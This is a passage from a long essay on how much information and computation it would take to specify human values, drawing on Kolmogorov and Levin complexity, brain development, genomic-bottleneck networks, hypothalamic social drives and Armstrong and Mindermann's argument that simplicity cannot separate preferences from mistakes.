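**AI training.** The largest training run of known size is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI. Developers rarely publish such numbers, so outsiders estimate them from chips and training time, or from test scores. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* reports that estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The newest models have only informal estimates. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, puts the largest run of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, probably for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and expects about 2 ×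 10^28 by 2028.

A training run the size of the largest in 2026 would use about as many operations as two thousand childhoods at Cotra's rate, or one 80-trillionth as many as evolution. Epoch AI finds that training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace they would reach 10^41 operations in twenty years, but the pace can't last that long without much better chips. Current chips perform about 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would take 10^29 joules, about as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in 19,000 years.

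### What Levin complexity charges for

There is a well-known measure that combines length and time in one number, and it gives a very different impression. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x|y) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p, y) = x in t steps }

Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program that prints x verbatim gives an upper bound on Kt(x). Any better program must be shorter than that bound and stop within a known number of steps, so there are only finitely many to try.

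On this measure, 10^41 steps cost log₂ 10^41, or about 136 bits, which is 17 bytes.

| Computation | Operations | Charge under Kt | Largest 2026 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-year childhood, 10^15 operations per second | 6 × 10^23 | 79 bits | about 1/2,000 |
| Largest AI training run of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 90 bits | 1 |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 136 bits | 8 × 10^13 |
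| One 20-year childhood, atom by atom | 4 × 10^54 | 181 bits | 3 × 10^27 |

The logarithm in Kt makes sense because Leonid Levin, the computer scientist who devised the measure, was interested in searching for an unknown program. *Lecture 9. Resource bounded KC*, a set of slides from a course on Kolmogorov complexity, explains the idea by imagining that God makes a genome by flipping a coin to pick a program, then running it on a computer. A particular program of |p| bits turns up about once in 2^|p| tries, and if each try lasts t steps, the expected work is 2^|p| × t. The slides call the smallest such product the object's *age*, and Kt is the logarithm of that age.

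In a search like this, adding one bit of length doubles the number of candidates, and doubling the running time doubles the time needed to try each one. Both double the total search time, so they should count equally. Levin showed in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities* (1984) that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt is, up to a constant factor, the fastest way to solve any search problem whose solutions are easy to check.

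In *The Value of a Prompt*, Pass (2026) uses the same exchange rate to measure how much a hint helps a language model. A hint is worth b bits if the model would typically need 2^b times as many tokens to reproduce the result without it. Here too the bits express a ratio, so anyone who wants to know the amount of computation has to convert them back into tokens.

Someone who already has the program doesn't need to search for it, but does have to run every step. Running the whole of evolution takes more than 10^17 times as many steps as running a childhood, yet this adds only 57 bits to Kt. Minimizing Kt can therefore lead to absurd choices. If a short program for evolution exists, a programmer minimizing Kt would leave out the genome and rerun evolution, because storing the functional tenth of the genome takes about 620 million bits and saves only 57 bits of running time.

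The rate of one bit per doubling of running time can be changed. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) notes that a very short program that runs for a million years isn't very practical, and treats K and Kt as two points on a continuum of measures that give different weights to length and to the logarithm of running time. But storing the genome would score better only if each doubling counted for about 11 million bits. No single rate would suit everyone, because users have different computing resources.

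### A machine with 100 states

Arbital's entry on complexity of value describes a hypothetical case in which a short description of human value would be slow and harmful to run. A simple Turing machine, with 100 states for example, would pick out human value by rerunning evolutionary histories. It would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species to find one fairly similar to humanity.

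A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. With 100 states and two symbols, the table has 200 rules. Each rule needs one bit for the symbol to write, one bit for the direction to move, and about 6.66 bits for the next state, which can be any of the 100 states or a halt. The whole table takes about 1,730 bits, or 217 bytes. If a machine of this size could output v, K(v) would be at most slightly more than 1,730 bits, and human values would have lower Kolmogorov complexity than most emails.

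Nobody knows whether Arbital's 100-state machine exists, and there are reasons to doubt it. Hutter's most optimistic estimate for the length of a program that simulates known physics is 2,000 bytes, which is about nine times too long to fit in 100 states. The machine would therefore have to simulate a simpler world than ours in which something like human beings still evolves. It would also need a short test for similarity to humanity, which is close to what people were looking for in the first place. But Arbital gives 100 states only as an example, and its argument would be much the same with ten or a hundred times as many.

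The small number of states doesn't limit the running time in practice. A two-symbol machine with five states that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts can run for at most 47,176,870 steps. With six states, one known machine runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below it, before it halts. The work the machine has to do gives a more useful estimate. If each history takes as many operations as ours did by Cotra's figure, a hundred billion of them take 10^52 operations, or as many as 8 × 10^24 of the largest training runs of 2026. Histories that never produce an intelligent species would add to this. Kt adds 173 bits for the 10^52 steps, which brings the total to about 1,900 bits.

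A little extra information would avoid most of that work. Suppose each history starts from its own numbered seed. Writing down the number of the successful one takes 37 bits, and a program that contains this number can run that history alone, which takes 10^41 operations instead of 10^52. So v is 10^52 steps deep only at a significance of a few dozen bits, much as the gigabyte was. Kt doesn't improve, because the 37 bits added to the program cancel the 37 bits saved on time. The difficulty is learning the number, which requires running the search or finding the answer in some other way.

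Arbital's second objection to the machine is that it would cause an unacceptable amount of *mindcrime*, meaning harm to conscious beings inside a computation. About 10^11 human beings have been born. If each of the hundred billion species had as many members, the machine would create about 10^22 people, not counting the animals they evolved from. Natural selection works through early death, and for most of human history about half of all children died before adulthood. A faithful simulation of evolution would include such deaths, and the machine would then delete the survivors.

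The simulated creatures' reactions have to reveal what people value, so the machine has to reproduce whatever happens in a brain that makes people scream and beg for something to stop. Some philosophers deny that a simulated person can feel anything, but it would be hard to be confident that this involves no suffering. Someone who thought suffering was only 1% likely would still expect the equivalent of 10^20 people to suffer. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* assumes, for simplicity, that only the suffering of real humans matters, which avoids the issue.

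Reducing the harm isn't easy. A programmer could remove disease and hunger from the simulation, but those pressures helped select the drives that the machine is supposed to find, so removing them could change the result. Leaving out the creatures' inner lives would require a way to predict what the creatures would come to value without simulating them.

The machine fails Arbital's condition that methods for building AI be "viable and acceptable" because it needs 10^52 operations and creates people inside the simulation. Better computers help only with the first problem, while storing more information helps with both. With the 37-bit number, the program runs one history instead of a hundred billion, and with a genome and a description of a village it runs one childhood. Running that last program would be well within a large AI company's budget if Cotra's rate is right and somebody knew what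 to simulate, but the program would still create a child and 150 neighbours to find out what they care about.

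## Whether development can be shortened

A genome, a description of a village, the rules for simulating both and the outcomes of chance events together determine what a child will come to care about. Someone who had all of these might still want to work that out without simulating twenty years of her life, and in principle there could be a way to do so.

### Hiesinger's case for letting it grow

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, thinks development cannot be shortened. In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (Princeton University Press, 2021), he argues that earlier growth determines which of the genome's instructions a cell can act on. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain*, he writes that active parts of the genome make products "that themselves change what parts of the genome will be activated next".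 A stretch of DNA may do nothing until thirty different proteins are in the cell at once, which may happen only at one stage of growth.

Growth and learning also overlap. In the podcast interview *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (Brain Inspired, 2022), Hiesinger explains that waves of activity change the brain's connections before any signal arrives from the senses. Later, the genetic program depends on input at particular times. If nobody talks to a child during the critical period for language, some of her language abilities never develop. A simulator therefore can't finish the growth first and add the experience afterwards.

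He compares the genome to an apple seed. We know the seed will become an apple tree only because people have watched it happen, and he doubts that anyone could predict the tree from an unfamiliar DNA sequence. He admits that more optimistic geneticists disagree.

Hiesinger's mathematical example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that produces the next row by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each new cell depends on the three cells above it, so there are eight cases and 256 possible rules. Under rule 110, the new cell is black unless the three above it are all black, all white, or black only on the left. The rule is simple enough for a child to apply on squared paper, yet with a suitable first row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Hiesinger says the only way to get row 1000 is to grow it.

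The example supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. He calls the rule undecidable and takes that to mean unpredictable. But the questions that no program can decide are about the unlimited future, such as whether some pattern will ever appear. Any given row can be computed. Starting from a single black cell, reaching row 1000 takes about half a million cell updates, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

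Growth doesn't create information in Kolmogorov's sense either, any more than Minecraft's generator does when it expands a seed, although Hiesinger told TechTalks that a gigabyte of genome can produce much more than a gigabyte of information. Growth does take time, and that is where his argument has force. (He concedes that rule 110 is far too simple to be a good model of brain development.)

### What irreducibility would have to mean

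In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can effectively find its outcome except by tracing each step. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible because a formula gives the planet's position at any date.

In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) imagine a program that goes through states slightly different from the real ones and corrects the difference at the end. It never visits the real states, but it isn't a shortcut, so their definition of irreducibility allows for approximate paths. If f(t) is the state after t steps, f is irreducible when every program that computes f(t) has to follow approximately the same path as one that computes f(1), f(2) and so on in turn. They prove that no program can then compute f(t) faster than the step-by-step simulation.

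The definition concerns the number of steps, not the time they take. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that a faster computer can still perform every step sooner. At Cotra's rate, one chip simulates a child's brain in real time. If a thousand chips could share the work evenly, simulating an irreducible childhood would take about a week.

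Nobody has proved that brain development is irreducible, and such a proof wouldn't show that a person's values are irreducible too. Those values are R(f(t)), where f(t) is the brain at time t and R is the rule that derives values from a brain. R discards nearly everything about the brain, so there could be a shortcut to R(f(t)) even if there is none to f(t), and a proof would have to rule that out.

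The proof would also have to cover the right starting points. Rule 110 has no general shortcut, but an all-white row stays white, so its billionth successor can be written down immediately. Human genomes in human surroundings are a tiny fraction of the possible starting points for anything like a brain, and they may allow shortcuts that don't work elsewhere. Finally, the proof would have to rule out good approximations, since a usable specification only has to give some member of A, the set of value functions that people would accept.

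### Predictable in outline

Nobody can follow every molecule in a tank of gas, but the gas law pV = nRT gives the pressure well enough for most purposes. *Prediction* (2010) uses this example to show that a system can be predictable on a large scale even when its details are too complex to track.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for the same thing in all 256 of the simple cellular automata. They grouped cells into blocks, replaced each block with one symbol, and searched for a rule that predicts the symbols without reference to the individual cells. Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random, but if cells are grouped in threes and a block counts as black only when all three of its cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128. Each step of rule 128 covers three steps of rule 146 and removes one block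 from each end of a solid black stretch. We can therefore predict that a stretch of ten black blocks, or thirty cells, will disappear after fifteen steps of rule 146 without computing the random-looking pattern.

They found such a summary for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which matters most because it was the only one with a proof of irreducibility. But the predictable fact they found about rule 110, that the sequence 01010 can't appear after the first row, is not much use. They also describe a system in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so the whole system is irreducible, but somebody who cares only about the digits can ignore the letters.

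Values could be like the digits or like the letters. Biology gives some reason to hope they are like the digits, because much of development turns out right even when details go wrong. Hiesinger told Brain Inspired that researchers can kill half the cells early in the growth of part of a fly's visual system and find nothing wrong with the result, because the surviving cells fill the space. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) gives the example of blood vessels, which grow in response to cells that signal for oxygen, so no gene has to specify where each vessel goes.

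Some behaviour develops even without the usual early experience. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with old field mice, which dig long burrows with an emergency exit. Pups that grew up with deer mice, whose burrows have no emergency exit, still dug burrows like those of their genetic parents. In another experiment, researchers blocked all neural activity in fish during development, and the fish could swim as soon as the activity returned.

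Digging and swimming are innate skills, so these cases provide little evidence about values that people learn. A more general argument applies to learned values too. *Lost in translation* argues from the size of the genome that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everybody. Yet most people love their children and resent being cheated. Values that nearly everyone shares can't depend on wiring details that differ between any two people.

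This lets a simulator leave out detail. Simulating neurons instead of atoms reduces the computation by a factor of about 10^30, but the simulation must still run through every year of the child's development. Skipping those years requires a rule that predicts values directly from genes and surroundings. People have rough rules of this sort. For example, a girl who grows up in Osaka will probably speak Japanese and think that guests should take their shoes off. We know this from watching other children, which is also how we know what apple seeds grow into. Hiesinger calls that kind of prediction cheating, and it would be if the aim were to read values off the genome alone. But someone who just wants to know what humans value has no reason to accept that restriction.

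### Small networks that generate larger ones

Anthony Zador's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory has built artificial neural networks that work without growing in stages. Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador posted the first version of *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* in 2021, and the 2024 version, by Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, reports the main experiments. A small network, which stands for the genome, takes the labels of two neurons in a much larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the larger network's weights. The researchers then test the larger network before any training.

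To find a suitable small network, they train the large one for a while, fit the small one to its weights, use the small one to regenerate the large one, and repeat. They ran this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits.

| Task | Compression | Generated network, before learning | Ordinary network, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
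| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |

Guessing would score 10% in each case. On BeamRider, a video game, performance before learning was nearly perfect at 492-fold compression and stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold. HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal has to learn to run, was harder, and its main result used only 4.9-fold compression. All these ratios are far below the roughly 450,000-fold gap between the human genome and the brain's wiring.

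The photograph network's head start didn't make it learn faster. It began at a higher score and then improved along the same curve as a network that began from random weights. Weights generated for digits slightly slowed a network learning to sort pictures of clothing. But weights generated for photographs helped with house numbers as much as the original weights did, although the small networks had 92 times fewer parameters.

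*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, a June 2026 study, uses networks made of repeated modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. The network reads a stream of 0s and 1s and has to track several things at once. In one task, it reports whether the last two digits contain an odd number of 1s, and likewise for the last three, the last four and so on. In the other, it compares the latest digit with earlier ones. Each time the network learns one length, it gains a copy of the module to handle the next. The study compares training the weights between modules directly with having a small network generate them.

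Both ways worked for spans of up to 40 digits, but the second needed orders of magnitude fewer trained parameters. The generated weights were also much more regular. Two to six components were enough to reconstruct the generated weights of the first 30 modules with 90% fidelity, while the directly trained weights needed more than 25. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks also performed better when the researchers added noise to the weights. However, the small network generates only the links between modules. The researchers still trained the output connections on the task, so the accuracy of over 98% was measured after learning and isn't comparable with the 94% for digits.

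In one respect these experiments are the shortcut that Hiesinger says doesn't exist, since a single pass through a small network replaces all the stages of growth. But Zador's group could find the small network only by training the large one first. The 1,973 numbers that generate the digit network encode what it learned from tens of thousands of labelled images, so they contain part of e, experience, as well as g. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback from learning into the genome is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic.

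The results provide very little evidence about values. The researchers chose the score for each task, and a network that labels digits doesn't want anything. Children pick up new goals as they grow up, but none of the networks did so during its lifetime. The bottleneck may even make upbringing more important. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* predicts that organisms under tighter genetic limits will depend more on learning and surroundings after birth.

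Hiesinger conceded in 2021 that nobody had shown a grown network doing something that deep learning couldn't. Networks with no growth stage have since become far more capable, which weakens the case that intelligence requires growth. His narrower claim, that the biological route is the only known way to get a specifically human mind, is harder to dismiss.

### Copying a finished brain

Even an irreducible process has one shortcut, which is to copy a result it has already produced. Irreducibility concerns computing f(t) for every t. For a single finite result, as Zwirn and Delahaye observe, the fastest program is always one that contains the result and prints it. Every living adult is such a result, so in principle a user could copy a finished brain instead of regrowing one.

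For the worm *C. elegans*, copying wins on length as well as time. Its nervous system has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, according to *A critique of pure learning*. A table of which neurons connect to which takes at most 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds about 200 million. (The genome also has to build the rest of the worm.)

The comparison reverses in larger animals. *Constructive connectomics* puts a naive list of a mouse brain's connections at roughly 10 terabytes, and Shuvaev and colleagues estimate about 260 terabytes for the human cortex. A brain can also be stored partway through development. *Lost in translation* quotes a conservative prenatal figure of 10^14 bits, or 12.5 terabytes, at one bit per synapse.

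| What the program stores | Approximate length | What it still has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Genome and a record of the childhood | 1 gigabyte | Pregnancy and twenty years |
| Wiring at birth and a record of the childhood | 12.5 terabytes | Twenty years |
| Wiring of the adult cortex | 260 terabytes | Nothing |

These figures come from different methods, so only their rough sizes matter. Shortening development makes the description much longer and saves relatively little time. Storing the newborn's brain makes the description more than ten thousand times longer and saves nine months. Storing the adult's brain instead adds about 2 × 10^15 more bits and saves another twenty years, or 6 × 10^23 operations at Cotra's rate. Each of those extra bits saves about 300 million operations, which one current chip can do in a third of a microsecond.

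Copying an adult brain would be worthwhile for anyone who already had the data. But nobody can yet read a human brain in that detail, and a copy would need more than the wiring. The 260 terabytes list the connections but not their strengths. Hiesinger adds that even the strengths wouldn't be enough, because molecules that spread through whole regions of the brain change how the neurons there respond. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) warn that a replica could behave in unintended ways if it got physical details wrong or received different inputs, and they expect detailed simulations of the brain to be many years away.

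Compressing the copy might help with storage. The 92-fold ratio from the photograph experiment would shrink 260 terabytes to under 3. But the network's accuracy in that experiment fell from 89% to 76%, and nobody knows what a comparable loss would do to a person's values. If values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, the loss could be ruinous.

A copy also has the values of one particular person, faults included. Regrowing can show what somebody with the same genes would have cared about after a different childhood, which a copy can't. But it gives a different person each time unless the program also stores n, the record of developmental chance. Lachi and colleagues saw a simple version of this when their artificial genome specified only probabilities for the connections. They generated 100 networks from one such genome and had each control a simulated four-legged body, first with normal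 legs and then with longer ones. The networks' scores varied widely on both bodies.

### What an upbringing supplies

A program that regrows a person has to supply everything that development takes from outside, starting with a body. A brain has to learn to control whatever body develops, as Lachi and colleagues note, and the body depends on things like how much food there was. Many innate drives are also about the body, and a simulated child without a stomach can't learn anything from hunger.

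Shortening development by leaving out parts of a child's environment is risky because the genome can omit whatever children reliably find in the world. Kaznatcheev and Kording call this developmental compression, and they extend it to learning in infancy and childhood. The same signal can often trigger a developmental process whether it comes from a gene, another process or the environment. A programmer who leaves out mothers, daylight or conversation may therefore remove some of the instructions for development.

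Physical surroundings are fairly easy to imitate, since a floor is the same whoever walks on it. Caregivers are harder because they respond to the child. Suppose the program plays back a complete recording of a real childhood, including every word the mother spoke. Unless the simulation reproduces every chance event exactly, the simulated girl will eventually say something the real one didn't. She asks why the dog died, and the recorded mother tells her to finish her soup. From then on she is growing up among people who don't respond to what she does, and she will probably not come to care about other people in the usual way.

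The people around a simulated child have to be able to answer her. A program that simulates those people must either include fully developed human brains, at hundreds of terabytes each, or grow the people first. A language model might take less space to play the parents, but the human writing it learned from would then be part of the description. Real volunteers could raise her through a screen, but the simulation would then have to run at the speed of ordinary conversation, and her childhood would take twenty years.

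## Finding a generator and reading values out of it

The complete sequence of a human genome has been public since 2022, yet nobody can calculate from a genome whether the person who grows from it will care more about money or about friends. Part of the reason is that upbringing and chance matter too, but nobody knows which stretches of DNA describe the drives and learning rules either, so nobody can write out g, the innate machinery. Even someone with a perfect simulation of the adult would still have to work out what that adult values.

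### Searching for a short program

Suppose somebody has a string x and knows that some n-bit program prints it, but nothing else about the program. The obvious method is to try all 2^n candidates. Some of them would run forever, so the searcher has to stop each one after t steps, and the whole search can take 2^n × t steps. (Levin complexity is the logarithm of this product.) At a million operations per candidate, the computation used in the largest AI training run of 2026 is enough to try every program of 70 bits, or just under nine bytes. Each further byte makes the search 256 times longer, and the rough estimate for the human reward function was 200 kilobytes.

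Most real searches are guided by feedback, because a partly correct answer does better than a wrong one. A bicycle lock with ten dials has 10^10 settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. Natural selection gave similar feedback, since organisms with a slightly better drive left slightly more offspring. Feedback doesn't guarantee a short result, though. The network that Shaw and colleagues trained got steady feedback and still missed the short solution they had built by hand.

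A searcher also has to recognise the right program when they find it. This is easy for a string x, because they can compare the program's output with x. But nobody has a written copy of v, a person's adult values, to compare against. People have samples of v, such as choices and conversations, and many programs could match all the samples but differ on everything else.

Some objects have a short description that is very hard to recover from the object itself. Bennett calls them *cryptic* in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, and defines x as cryptic if every near-shortest program for x is deep relative to x. For example, a standard cipher can expand a secret 256-bit key into a gigabyte of random-looking data in a few seconds. The cipher and the key together make a short, fast program. But somebody who has the gigabyte and the cipher without the key knows no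 better method than trying keys, and there are about 10^77 of them. (Nobody has proved that secure ciphers exist, so nobody has proved that this gigabyte is cryptic.)

Unlike the gigabyte in the hash example, the cipher's gigabyte is quick to produce, but recovering the program from it is slow. An object can therefore have a small K and a short running time, yet its short program can be impossible to find in practice for anyone who has only the object.

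Human values are probably easier to work out than a cipher key. Cryptographers design ciphers so that changing one bit of the key changes about half of the output, which means a nearly correct guess looks no better than a wrong one. By contrast, most small genetic differences change a person slightly or not at all. Biologists can also examine the hypothalamus directly instead of inferring innate drives from behaviour alone.

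### The search for innate social drives

Byrnes has been looking for the innate part of human social life since 2019. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint he first posted in 2024, he asks how genes could produce compassion, spite and the wish to follow norms. He wants an answer in "legible pseudocode" that fits everyday behaviour, makes evolutionary sense and corresponds to actual neurons.

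Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* follows Byrnes in dividing the brain into parts that learn and parts that contain innate drives. It uses this division to explain why humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. Social drives are hard to explain because, as Turner noted, genes can't refer to concepts a person has yet to learn. If Jun tells you that Xiu finds you attractive, something innate reacts, but no gene can contain the concept of Xiu.

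*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a way around this. Suppose you run into a friend who has just lost her job. Crude innate detectors respond to her face, voice and walk, and switch on a signal that roughly means "thinking of a person". For a fraction of a second, this signal turns your attention away from your own bodily feelings. Your cortex still represents feelings, but because you are attending to your friend, it represents the ones associated with her. Another part of your brain has learned from your own experience which of these representations accompany actual displeasure. It now signals displeasure, and because the "person" signal is on, the innate circuit treats the displeasure as hers.

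The reward you get is then roughly

reward = f × a × q,

where q is how pleased the other person seems (negative for displeasure), a is how much seems to be at stake for you, and f is positive for friends and negative for enemies. The formula leaves out details, but it shows how one circuit could produce both compassion and spite. Byrnes thinks it also produces the desire for approval, because it responds most strongly when somebody looks at you or speaks to you, which is when that person is thinking about you. The formula takes up one line. Most of the length of a full description would be in how the brain computes f, a and q.

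Byrnes regards the crude detectors and the learned predictors as "rock-solid" but the specific drives as new and speculative. He doesn't know which neurons represent friend and enemy, but guesses that they are somewhere in the middle of the hypothalamus. In *Social drives 1*, from November 2025, he estimates that humans have dozens of innate drives. He expects separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared.

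The explanations also need revision. A commenter on *Social drives 2* objected that the desire for approval could keep people enforcing a norm but couldn't get them to start. Concern for victims could lead people to start enforcing norms against harm, but people also punish harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes. The proposed answer was that other causes come first and that the desire for approval builds on the social patterns they create.

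The strongest experimental evidence is about loneliness and comes from mice. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, kept adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their sisters. Mice that had been isolated longer spent more time together afterwards, and about an hour of company made up for five days alone. Six strains differed a good deal in how strongly they reacted, which suggests that genes influence how strong the drive is.

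The researchers found one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that is active during isolation and another that is active during reunion. Switching the isolation neurons on with light made mice that already had company seek more of it, and switching them off made isolated mice seek less. Mice also avoided a chamber where light switched these neurons on, so having them active seems to be unpleasant. This comes close to identifying a line of the generator, but that line is about wanting company, and a mouse can want company without caring how the other mouse feels.

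For humans, researchers so far have something like a parts list. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, a 2025 atlas, records which genes are active in 433,369 cell nuclei from 11 donors. *From identity to function*, a review by some of the same researchers, reports that the cells fall into 452 clusters, each a set of cells with similar gene activity. That is a manageable number, but many of the cells aren't neurons, and the atlas doesn't record what the neurons compute or which others they connect to. When the researchers compared three regions with the same regions in mice, a third of the neuron clusters existed only in humans, so some of the human generator may have no counterpart in a mouse.

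The drives also affect one another. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that the need for company may reach the brain's reward system in the same way as hunger does, but adds that hunger changes social behaviour and parenting. *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026) calls the mechanisms that coordinate feeding, anxiety and social behaviour "incompletely understood". A list of drives would therefore also need the rules for combining them.

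Byrnes thinks a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain is possible within years, and a human one some time later if somebody funds it. That would help a great deal with g. It would help less with his other worry, described in *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), that human social instincts may have their good effects only in somebody who lives at human speed, among other humans, where nobody has too much power.

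### From drives to values

Even a complete list of drives would not be a list of values. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers a powerful agent whose only drive is the one that makes people want their friends to feel good. Such an agent might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Most people have that drive but would hate that outcome, because other drives and a lifetime of learning have given them different views about how to treat friends. So the reward signals that train a person can favor quite different actions from the values the person ends up with.

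R, the rule that reads values off a finished brain, therefore has to do more than find the reward signals. It could also use what the person does, but a person's actions can suggest conflicting values. Suppose a simulation has produced a grown woman called Ana. She sets her alarm for six so that she can swim before work. When it rings, she turns it off and goes back to sleep, and by nine she is annoyed with herself. R would have to determine whether she values the swim or the sleep.

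Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat such behaviour as the product of two unknowns. Let B be a complete list of what Ana would do in every possible situation. Let W be her reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner P turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her skill, laziness and bias. A pair fits if P(W) = B. Here are four pairs that fit, with invented numbers for the sensible one:

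| Explanation | Reward for sleeping | Reward for swimming | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.3 | 0.8 | Aims for high reward, but gives the next few minutes too much weight |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and looks up the action in B |

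All four explanations predict that Ana will turn off the alarm, but they differ on how to help her. On the sensible explanation, a helper should get her out of bed. On the greedy one, the helper should let her sleep, because the greedy reward function gives a 1 to whatever she does and a 0 to everything else. On the indifferent one, it doesn't matter what the helper does.

The anti-rational explanation also favours getting her up, but only because it favours the opposite of everything she does. If Ana snatches her hand away from a hot stove, then under that explanation snatching it away has a value of −1 and leaving it there has a value of 0, so a helper who believed the explanation would hold her hand on the stove.

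More observation can't settle the matter, since B already includes every situation. Every reward function fits B, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and does B anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

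### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann gave a short proof that this approach does not work here when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

Take any pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives B, so a program for the pair needs only a little extra code to produce B:

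K(B) ≤ K(P, W) + c₁.

Going the other way, a little code turns B into any of the three degenerate pairs, meaning the greedy, anti-rational and indifferent ones. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that goes through the possible actions and keeps the one with the highest score. So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(B) + c₂ ≤ K(P, W) + c₁ + c₂.

This holds for every pair that fits, including the shortest, so the degenerate pairs are within a small constant of the minimum. In ordinary programming languages, c₁ and c₂ should be small.

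A similar argument applies to the sensible pair itself. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before it starts, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a few bits. So even if simplicity favoured the sensible pair, it would hardly distinguish Ana's values from their exact opposite.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as B, so it still ranks near the top when running time counts. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, also fails, because one could use the greedy trick in some situations and the indifferent trick in the rest.

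All this shows that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as possible. It leaves open whether the sensible pair is equally simple, in which case the result would be a tie. Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible pair is longer, and they present this as a conjecture. Since any pair determines B, its length is, up to small terms,

K(P, W) ≈ K(B) + K(P, W | B),

and the last term is the information it takes to separate values from mistakes once the behaviour is known.

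Their evidence for a large last term comes from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to determine how much of each person's bid is bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked volunteers which choices between gambles were rational, and the volunteers disagreed. When the researchers argued for one answer, some volunteers changed their minds.

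The experiments on bids are weaker evidence than they seem, because B already contains every bid. B doesn't contain a standard for which bids were wrong, but that standard might be short. The disagreements are better evidence. They suggest that several standards fit human behaviour about equally well, and that specifying one of them therefore takes extra bits.

A small difference in length is enough to make Occam's razor favour the wrong explanation. Suppose a page of instructions for separating mistakes from preferences took 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes. That is far less than any estimate of K(v). But under the usual form of the razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so the sensible pair would start out less probable than the indifferent one by a factor of about 10^4816. Both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so no observation of behaviour could make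 up the difference. Values can therefore be impossible to find by looking for the shortest explanation of B, even if they are easy to write down for somebody who has B and the right page.

### Assumptions that would select the sensible pair

The page of instructions would contain what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly.

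Economists have a very short rule for inferring values from behavior, which is that people prefer what they choose. It excludes the anti-rational and indifferent explanations, but it also implies that Ana prefers to sleep.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often assume instead that people are noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. This assumption allows for occasional slips but not for habits. If Ana turns off the alarm nine mornings out of ten and swims on the other, these researchers would treat the swim as a slip and infer that sleeping is worth about 2.2 units more to her than swimming, because e^2.2 is about 9.

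A better assumption for this case is that people give too much weight to the next few minutes. Then what Ana does at ten in the evening, when she sets the alarm, is better evidence of her values than what she does at six in the morning. Owain Evans and colleagues built this kind of bias into their methods in 2015. The assumption leads to the answer most people would give, but somebody had to decide to trust Ana's evening choice. A night owl with a strict upbringing might say that Ana sets the alarm out of guilt and that her morning choice shows what she really wants.

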